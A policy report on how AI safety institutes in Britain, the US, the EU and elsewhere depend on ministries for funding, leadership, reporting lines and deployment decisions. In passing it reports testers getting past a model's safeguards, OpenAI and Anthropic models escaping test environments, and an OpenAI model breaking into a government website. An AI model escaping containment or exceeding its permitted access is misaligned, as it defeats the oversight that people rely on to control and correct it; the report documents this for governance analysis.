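# How AI safety institutes work with the ministries that control AI deployment and funding

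## AI safety institutes and the ministries that decide

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up theirs in 2024, France and India in early 2025, and Australia later. Their official names differ, and some have changed more than once, but this report calls them all institutes.

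Most institutes are advisory bodies that can study and recommend but cannot compel or forbid. Ministries of defence, commerce and the interior, and the offices of presidents and prime ministers, decide which AI systems the state uses, what stays secret and how much money an institute gets. An institute's findings about a model, even if correct, may change nothing if these officials are free to ignore them.

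### What an institute does

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), British ministers gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three jobs were to evaluate advanced models, do basic research on safety, and share information between companies, governments and the public. To evaluate a model, testers systematically examine the properties that bear on harm, including whether it helps an unskilled person attack computers or make a chemical or biological weapon, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself. An evaluation done before a company releases the model, or before an agency starts to use it, is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

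In November 2024 the US institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (Brookings, 2025), the testers measured the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and tested its safeguards. They compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The new version was more capable in every area, and the testers got past its safeguards with publicly known methods, but no rule required Anthropic to act on either finding.

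More recent tests are narrower and harder to prepare for. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, built with the US testing body, whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best were right about two-thirds of the time. Models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. Scale keeps the questions out of circulation so that developers cannot train on them. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, said the government has to analyse the results and "ultimately make the policy decisions".

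The British government had set similar limits on its institute in 2023. The institute would not declare any system "safe", be responsible for release decisions, or run its evaluations as a pass/fail test.

### Why governments built testers and not regulators

The need for access to models explains much of why the institutes test models without regulating them. In 2023 the companies carried out most evaluations of the strongest models themselves, and nobody outside could check the results. No British law entitled officials to see a model before release, so the government asked, and the leading companies pledged to give its testers priority access. The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that its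 successor added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Oliver Ilott, speaking as director of the UK institute, told a standards meeting covered by MLex that developers submit models because they want to learn of problems in them. Developers benefit when an institute finds a fault and reports it to them, but they have less reason to welcome a body that can fine them for it.

Governments also wanted results that both industry and its critics would believe. Brookings points to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, which has tested facial recognition software since 2017. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, NIST ranks them by accuracy across sex, age and race, and customers use the rankings to choose. This example makes voluntary testing look somewhat better than it is, because buyers of inaccurate facial recognition suffer from the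 inaccuracy themselves, whereas a firm that buys a chatbot loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. A different argument for a state laboratory applies to harms like that attack. The British government said in 2023 that tests touching national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

Britain and the United States moved quickly to set up their institutes, without waiting for legislation. Britain's began on the day it was announced, when the government made its existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) placed the new institute inside NIST in the same week as the presidential order it was to support. The European Union did legislate, and its AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026,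 almost three years after the British and American announcements.

In Britain the choice also followed from a wider policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces it to 2022, when the government directed existing regulators to govern how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* still made a case for targeted, binding requirements on developers of highly capable models at some later date. Parliamentarians learned little when they asked about such measures. Asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, repeated that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same reply to a question on binding regulatory functions. By August 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments, the AI minister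 Kanishka Narayan was prepared to "look at" a law requiring testing before deployment, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Narayan also called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", something it shared only with the United States.

The drawback of the arrangement is that a company can decline or delay an evaluation, or release its model first. The US institute published its pre-deployment evaluation of o1 on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI released the full version to the public. Customers could still learn from the evaluation, but it came too late to inform a public debate about whether to release the model.

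### New names in London and Washington

Ministers who set up an institute by announcement can change it the same way. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

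Kyle's statement to parliament, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented all this as a better label for priorities the team had always had. The 2023 founding paper does not support this, since it listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy under one of the four headings for early evaluations.

Outsiders interpreted the change differently. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, saw a turn towards defence because the UK institute would now work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Brookings approved of the change and thought the new name might signal that Britain was moving from speculation about runaway AI to more ordinary dangers. Later events have not supported Brookings's reading. The institute's mandate dropped social harms in 2025 but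 kept loss of control. In November 2026 the institute warned the prime minister by letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation under the guise of national security. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made the center industry's main point of contact in government. The center's tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and searching for backdoors in foreign systems. The center was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"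 of American technology abroad.

FedScoop judged at the time that the institute's main role was more or less the same, while Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation. Both descriptions fit, because the institute kept testing models but now also had the job of defending American firms against foreign rules, including some firms whose models it tests.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. By 28 October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because the order applied to the whole executive branch, the new name is weak evidence of any change in the center's work. Scale's partnership, which began under the original institute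 in February 2025, continued through both renamings.

### Four powers that ministries hold

Testing gives an institute knowledge. What the state then does about a model depends on powers that sit elsewhere.

Ministries buy and deploy AI systems, so they make the final decisions about using them. When Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, it took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the department kept the search for new uses of AI in the public sector. On the day the government renamed the institute in 2025, a separate Sovereign AI unit announced an agreement with Anthropic on how AI might transform public services. The institute's staff may know more than anyone else in government about a model's weaknesses, but officials outside the institute sign the contracts.

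Ministries decide how much money an institute gets, though the institute can argue for funding and plan around it. In 2023 the British government promised its institute funding for the rest of the decade, provided it kept demonstrating the need. Ministers added £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Ministries can classify information, which lets their authorized officials decide who may read a finding, including one made by the institute itself. Under Lutnick's 2025 mandate, the US center leads "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. It coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, which presumably lead the secret work.

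Ministries also restrict products and exports. The US Department of Commerce has authorised the sale of advanced chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The US center sits within the same department and gets its money and instructions through it, but the center's mandate gives it no part in export decisions beyond regular contact with the bureau that handles them. US export restrictions can apply to models as well as chips. They stopped Anthropic's Mythos model because of its cyber capabilities, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

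### Five decision rights

A body's formal role in a decision, called its decision right, can range from having no say to making the decision. Five levels cover this range.

| Decision right | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The decider tells the body what it has decided or is about to do | A water company writes to a street that it will cut off the supply on Tuesday morning |
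| Consulted | The decider asks for the body's view first, and may ignore it | A school asks parents about a new uniform, then picks one itself |
| Answered | The decider may refuse the advice, but has to reply by a deadline and give reasons | An employee asks for different hours; the employer can say no, but must explain why within a set time |
| Must agree | The decision has no effect until the body consents | Two people own a house together, and neither can sell it without the other's signature |
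| Decides | The body takes the decision itself | A driving examiner passes or fails a candidate |

When a ministry must answer an institute as well as consult it, the ministry still makes the final decision, but it has to give written reasons that a parliament or court can later hold against it. This requirement is called a duty to respond. A stronger rule, usually called concurrence, prevents the ministry from acting without the institute's agreement.

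A body's level of formal involvement can differ from one decision to the next. Under their access agreements, institutes learn early about models a company plans to release, but they have no formal part in the release itself. They may have no right to any involvement in a ministry's decision to buy the same model, unless another rule or agreement gives them one.

An advisory institute can also have much more influence than its rights give it. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, quoted the institute's letter of November 2026 to a parliamentary committee and then asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That attention depended on the prime minister's interest, though, and a successor could ignore the next letter.

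### Ten bodies compared

Each row of the table has a date because governments often reorganise these bodies. Britain did so most recently. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* describes how Burnham dissolved the technology department in 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The rows for Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and India describe the original arrangements, which may have changed since.

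| Body | Host department | Legal basis | Powers | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Government decision, 2023 | Tests and advises; access is voluntary | Autumn 2026 |
| US: CAISSI | Department of Commerce, within NIST | Department's decision, 2023; no statute in March 2025 | Tests and advises under voluntary agreements | October 2026 |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act, 2024 | Can demand information and model access, order measures; fines through the Commission | December 2026 |
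| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | National AI Plan | Tests, and supports regulators and agencies | June 2026 |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT, through a state research institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Tests and researches | January 2026 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its IT promotion agency | Government decision | Develops test methods and guidance | February 2024 |
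| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with a university centre | Government designation | Tests and researches | May 2024 |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | Tests and researches | November 2024 |
| France: INESIA | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Government decision | Coordinates existing public laboratories | January 2025 |
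| India: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Government programme | Coordinates research by partner institutions | January 2025 |

Seven of the ten sit under a ministry or agency for industry, commerce or technology, which is usually also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Australia's AI Safety Institute is typical of the newer ones. Its stated goals are to analyse and test new models, support regulators and agencies, and shape safe development in Australia's interests. It works with AI companies through memorandums of understanding, written agreements that are usually not enforceable in court. Enforcement belongs to the regulators it supports, under existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and online safety.

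### The exception in Brussels

Only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to act. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains these powers article by article.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the office require a developer to hand over technical documentation and summaries of training data. If that information is not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to source code. Under Article 93, the office can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open a structured dialogue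 with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there binding.

These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for a developer that ignores an information request or refuses access. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* applies the 3 percent ceiling to such refusals and attributes the lower figures to a different article of the Act, on giving misleading information to national authorities.

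The AI Office has used the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Some requests, about safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogue the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue fails.

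Two things limit these powers for now. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office is also short of staff. Dagens PS reports that it has about 145 people and cites an estimate by the researcher Théophile Touzet that about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models, and that this work probably needs more than 150.

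The AI Office also differs from the other nine bodies in that it is part of the European Commission, which imposes the fines, so the same institution tests models and decides what to do about them. It has a share in one of the four ministerial powers, the power to restrict products, and uses it against the companies that provide models. A national interior ministry that buys a model is a customer, so Articles 91 to 93 give the office no power over the purchase unless it takes the model off the market altogether.

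## Who the institute reports to, who appoints its head and who pays

An institute's host department, the ministry or office it sits in, controls it through the reporting line, the choice of its head and the yearly budget. In 2026 the American and British governments used these controls within months of each other, and both moved their institutes closer to the head of government. Britain's institute then got more money. At the start of November, the US center had no permanent director and its small budget was unchanged.

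### Reporting lines

An institute's reporting line is the chain of officials who may instruct it and who answer for what it does. Formally, the US center's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary. Until July 2026, the UK institute reported to the technology secretary, who ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* calls the institute a directorate of DSIT, so its staff worked for the technology secretary much as other officials there did.

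A minister can redirect such a body with a letter. In a 2025 letter published by the UK Parliament, the technology secretary wrote that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from any source, open or closed. That order widened the institute's work, though in the same year he also removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit.

The institute also benefits from reporting to a minister. Testers who find a dangerous flaw need to reach someone who can act on it, and a minister responsible for the institute has a reason to take its findings to cabinet colleagues. The minister's rank also helps where companies' cooperation is voluntary, because a developer may find it easier to put off a researcher than a secretary of state.

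Senior officials can also leave an institute out. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The Department of Commerce was a named participant, but its testing center was not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A month earlier, a White House national security memo had named security officials in its passage on AI threats and omitted the center, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Center staff may have contributed to both through their department, but a body that others can reach only through its parent organization often learns of decisions late.

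### Two directors in three months

The Department of Commerce chooses the center's director without a Senate vote. A department that picks its own candidate is more likely to listen to that person afterwards, but the weakness of this arrangement is that the department can usually remove the director just as freely. Britain linked its institute to government even more closely by giving one person two jobs. In early 2026, Wikipedia's article on the institute listed Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

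Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director of the US center on Monday 20 April 2026 and was no longer in the post by Thursday. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the Department of Commerce selected someone else, and that a department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

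Unnamed officials gave the Washington Post a different account, which Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises. They said the White House forced Burns out for having worked at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration after refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The Wall Street Journal's sources also said the White House asked Burns to resign, and some White House officials linked the request to the dispute.

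The two versions differ on who made the decision and why. The White House account is more likely, because two newspapers heard it from their own sources, while the department's version gives no reason for the decision. However, the sources for the White House account would not be named.

Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Many of the people who know best how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. If a former employer's dispute with the government can end an appointment in four days, such candidates will hesitate to give up their shares for the job.

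The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A Commerce spokesman announced the choice and praised Fall's "scientific leadership". Fall resigned in July. A department spokesperson confirmed the departure to MeriTalk (*CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*), and NDTV reported that the administration gave no reason. During Fall's three months as director, the White House had told the center to stop publishing its assessments and had launched Gold Eagle without it. Either could have been a reason to leave, but nobody has said on the record that it was.

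Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of the center. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes the department as saying that Raman would "continue to oversee" the center, so there was one fewer layer between the center's head and the commerce secretary. In principle that helps, since the person speaking for the center now runs an agency. But Raman has that agency to run, and an acting head is badly placed to make long-term plans or refuse an instruction. Almost four months later, the center still had no permanent director.

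The UK institute also had an interim head in early 2026, Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An interim appointment alone is therefore weak evidence that a government wants to control its testers. The American case is more worrying because one director was dismissed in the first week and the next left within a few months.

### The White House and the US center

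Around the time of Burns's dismissal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly gave up some control over the center by inviting two White House officials to co-manage it. Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross was then the National Cyber Director. This account comes from a Reuters summary, carried by CNA, of a report by the news site The Information, which cited one unnamed senior official at the Department of Commerce.

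Events in the following months fit the claim. In June, Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. The White House also had the center take down its May announcement of the agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Both orders came from outside the department that employs the center's staff. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more say over model testing, and some resented it. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded on the record that the entire administration was "working closely together".

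A signed letter gives some support to the same conclusion. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking the administration to let the center continue its work and publish it where possible. Lutnick, the center's formal superior, was one of five people who received a copy. The letter is good evidence that Budd thought it useful to ask Cairncross and Kratsios, but it does not prove that they were running the center, because Cairncross's reported part in the publication halt was reason enough to write to him.

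On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, a White House official, said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions because of coordination problems with the Department of Commerce. The report did not name the three officials who would move. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

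In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026), two former government officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center, but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the director of national intelligence, and to a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned from outside advisers.

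The appointments and departures are on the record, but the reports of the invitation to co-manage, the October plan and the informal reporting line come from unnamed current or former officials. The Information and the Associated Press may have described two stages of one change, or the White House may have settled for less than it first planned.

An informal reporting line has its own problems. When a government formally transfers a unit, it normally writes down who is in charge and whose budget funds it, and a legislature can question the new superior. Under the arrangement the former officials described, the Department of Commerce still employs and pays the staff, but someone else tells them what to do. If the instructions conflict, the staff have no written rule to cite. If a test result disappears, the department and the White House can each refer questions to the other.

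The arrangement also depends on who holds a few jobs. In November the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, until then the chief information officer of the Defense Department, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. If the October plan has gone ahead, the center's leaders now answer partly to Davies, who came directly from one of the largest buyers of AI in government.

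### The UK institute moves to the Cabinet Office

Britain's change was quicker and more public. On taking office in July 2026, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which dated only from 2023. According to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026), science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office itself took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute.

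The government argued that technology is the foundation of all industry and public services and so should not have a ministry to itself. It wanted a stronger centre of government, and the fact sheet announced a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet with an AI Taskforce inside it. According to Computer Weekly, the minister Ruth Anderson said the institute would belong to this office. The published reasons were mostly about growth and the civil service adopting AI faster. The fact sheet listed the institute among the things that had to move "to deliver this step change" and contained no separate argument about testing.

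Critics, whose arguments Raconteur collected, objected mainly to the loss of the department. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, estimates that setting up a new department costs £15 million or more, with a much larger loss in productivity. It also looked at earlier merged ministries, such as the Department of Trade and Industry, which Edward Heath created in 1970. Later governments broke them up because they were hard to run and the larger sectors crowded out the smaller ones.

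Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time. Industry estimates put the delay at up to six months. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Downing Street replied that spreading the department's functions would embed technology in economic policy. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said the change brought technology closer to industrial policy.

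Most of these objections apply more to the rest of DSIT than to the institute. The government did not split the institute up or merge it into a larger unit. Being crowded out by bigger sectors is a risk for science policy inside a business department, but much less of one for a testing body in the Cabinet Office. Only Hogarth's warning applies directly to the institute. As its chair, he is in a position to know its staff, and AI companies can offer them far more money than the civil service can.

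The Cabinet Office, the institute's new host, is also under pressure to shrink. It planned to save £67 million in 2026-27 through a smaller workforce and fewer buildings, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). These plans predate the institute's arrival and may not affect it, but a department that is cutting its own staff will look closely at the institute's staffing too.

The institute's funding rose three months after it moved to the Cabinet Office, and in November the prime minister quoted its warning letter to a parliamentary committee. This is some evidence that the move has helped the institute. But ministers might well have paid more for testing wherever the institute was based, because several AI security incidents preceded the increase. OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website.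 On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, The Straits Times reported. The Treasury announced the new money two days later.

### What the institutes cost

The Associated Press puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The UK figure comes from the department's plans in DSIT (2025), which set aside £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. The conversions below use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million.

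In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute. That averages C$10 million a year, which is no more than the American sum.

| Budget | Sum as announced | Per year, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian institute | C$50 million over five years | About $7 million |
| US center | $10 million a year | $10 million |
| UK institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | About $89 million |
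| UK institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30, as planned in 2025 | £60 million a year | About $80 million |
| UK defence research and development, 2026/27 | Over £2 billion | Over $2.7 billion |

The last row, from techUK's *Spending Review 2025*, exaggerates the gap because it covers all British defence research, of which AI is only a part. Still, the Ministry of Defence spends more than thirty times the institute's yearly budget on developing new technology. The 2026 Budget set aside £400 million for equipping the Army with the latest drones alone, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, which is more than the UK institute was due to receive in six years.

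The British budget fell 9 percent, from £66 million to £60 million, and the plan then held it at that level for four years. With inflation at 2 percent, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £57 million bought in 2026/27. DSIT described the sum as enough to maintain current operations, but the models that the institute has to test have become far more capable and numerous.

The £120 million announced in October 2026 changes this, but the amount per year is unclear. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the AI Security Institute's money, although it does for some other promises, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies the economic effects of AI and £10 million a year for work on jobs. If the government spreads the £120 million over the three financial years from 2027/28, the AI Security Institute will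 have about £100 million a year ($134 million). If the government spends it all in one year, the institute's budget will triple to £180 million and then return to £60 million. That would suit a large purchase of computing power but would be a poor way to hire people.

### Who sets the sum, and how fast it can fall

In Britain, the Treasury agrees a total with each department for several years in a spending review, and the department divides the money among its programmes. Civil Service World reported that the 2025 review gave DSIT £2 billion for the government's AI plan, including £240 million for the institute. Parliament votes on spending each year in large blocks, so MPs rarely vote separately on something as small as the institute.

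DSIT warned readers to treat the four-year figures as a guide. It wanted to be able to move money between years, take back unspent programme money and "deprioritise investment" that did not deliver. A minister could therefore shrink the institute before the next spending review.

Departments can also change their budgets mid-year through supplementary estimates, which parliament approves towards the end of the year. In 2025/26 DSIT recorded an extra £40.5 million this way for AI Exemplars, a programme for using AI in government. The increase was equal to about 60 percent of what the institute received that year.

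The American sum is easier to cut. Congress normally funds NIST one year at a time, and the center gets its share through NIST. The center has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware notes, so no law obliges the department to keep it going, although some lawmakers want to change that. An administration can shrink the center at the start of the next financial year by asking Congress for less money, or to some extent sooner by leaving posts empty. Canada has promised funding for five years, but its parliament also has to approve the money annually.

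A budget cut damages an institute quickly, and the damage takes longer to reverse. An institute's main assets are its staff, the test methods they have built and the trust of the companies that give them access. Staff who leave after a cut will often go to AI companies, and if funding returns a year later, the institute has to compete with those companies to rehire them.

Companies have asked for better-funded testers. OpenAI called in June for the US center to have more resources and responsibilities. In Britain, techUK's *Budget Bytes* celebrated the £120 million as something the trade association had requested in its Budget submission. This support suggests that the institutes are competent, since companies would be unlikely to ask for more tests if they learned nothing from them. But companies also have a self-interested reason to prefer a civilian tester with no power to delay a product.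 According to the Wall Street Journal, they may worry that national security officials would consider their models risky and slow their release.

### Promoting an industry and testing its products

When Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure. Evaluating and enhancing can conflict. The department wants American companies to sell more AI at home and abroad, and a finding that an American model helps people build weapons, published in the same month as a trade mission, would work against that aim.

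The department can also restrict sales, and it was involved in doing so in June 2026. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the government imposed strict export controls and that Anthropic then took its most advanced models offline entirely. The White House said the dispute began when an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party got access to the Mythos model. Almost three weeks later, Lutnick lifted the restrictions and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. One cabinet member is therefore responsible for promoting Anthropic's industry, testing its models and deciding whether it may sell them again.

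The conflict affects American and Chinese models differently, because a department that wants American models to win welcomes bad results for Chinese ones. The center has published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In the letter defending the center, Budd praised it for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". The findings may be entirely right, but a tester whose supporters in Congress value it for criticising foreign products has less to gain from criticising domestic ones.

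No source shows the Department of Commerce changing a result to help a company, and in its early years the center also published tests of American models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the department's double role gives it a standing reason to prefer some findings over others. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has acted on that reason, because unpublished findings and tests that were never ordered leave no public record.

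A commerce ministry may still be a good place for testing. Companies are used to dealing with the Commerce Department, and by May 2026 its center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Companies might have given a police or intelligence agency less access. The department also employs NIST's measurement scientists, whose work on standards gives the tests a technical base that a new agency would have to build from scratch.

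Britain has moved its institute, but one minister still has a role in both AI safety and growing the AI industry. Before July 2026, Kanishka Narayan was the junior minister for AI and covered both the institute and AI's economic opportunities, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. Narayan now attends cabinet and serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, which is in charge of growing the industry. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a parliamentary committee wrote to Narayan to ask about the escaped OpenAI agents.

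The Cabinet Office now also leads the effort to get civil servants to use AI, so it oversees both the adoption of AI models and the institute that tests them. If the institute finds that a model is easy to manipulate, the finding may be awkward for officials in the same department who have just told every ministry to adopt it. This conflict of interest is perhaps milder than the one in a commerce ministry, because a government that uses a faulty model suffers some of the harm itself.

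### The price of being close to power

The argument for placing testers near the president or prime minister is practical. The White House official who spoke to The Information said AI decisions were being made at the White House, while the center was in another building under another boss. If so, a finding can take weeks to reach the people who need it and can be softened on the way. Supporters quoted by the Associated Press add that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

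Some critics told the agency that the executive branch might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons and tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thought the appointments around the president turn model safety into a national security question, which officials decide in secret while overlooking privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

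So far, the British experience supports the first group and the American experience supports the second. The UK institute has received more money, and the prime minister quotes it in public. The US center's budget is unchanged, its director is only acting, and it has published no new reports. But both moves are only months old, and the two governments had different attitudes to AI testing long before either move, so distance from the top of government probably explains only part of the contrast.

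How the two bodies were moved may explain more. Burnham's government announced the transfer on an official page, told parliament about it and named a minister whom committees can question, so members would at least know whom to ask if the prime minister began to suppress the institute's findings. American officials have had to rely on the press and on former colleagues speaking anonymously to learn who is directing the center.

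Being close to a prime minister's office also ties an institute to the fortunes of one leader. A commerce or science ministry usually has many other things to do and may leave its testers alone for years. A prime minister's office changes its priorities with each new prime minister, and often sooner. The UK institute has kept testing models under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham, but each change of leader or policy has given ministers another chance to decide its purpose.

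## Agreements, task forces and shared teams

An institute has one host department, but other departments make most government decisions about AI. A health ministry buys its own chatbot, an interior ministry drafts the law on fraud, and a defence ministry runs its own laboratories. The institute cannot instruct these ministries, so it works with them through written agreements, task forces, shared teams and coordinating bodies that answer to a president or prime minister.

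Governments can set up agreements, task forces and shared teams quickly because none of them requires legislation. An institute also gains expertise that it could never afford to hire. But a ministry usually joins because it expects some benefit, and it can stop cooperating once the benefit ends.

### A memorandum on testing what agencies buy

The General Services Administration (GSA) handles purchasing for much of the US government and oversees federal contracts worth more than $116 billion. It also runs USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try out generative AI tools without building their own systems. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

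On 18 March 2026, GSA and the US center announced a memorandum of understanding on how to test the models on this platform. The two agencies signed it, but the idea came partly from the White House. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, had already told the center to publish guidelines that agencies could use for their own evaluations.

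Under the agreement, the center gives GSA software tools and advice on testing methods, and helps it choose benchmarks, interpret the scores and try models out in real federal work, according to GSA. GSA provides the platform, the agencies that use it and its experience of government purchasing. Together they are to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies on testing systems before use and checking their performance afterwards.

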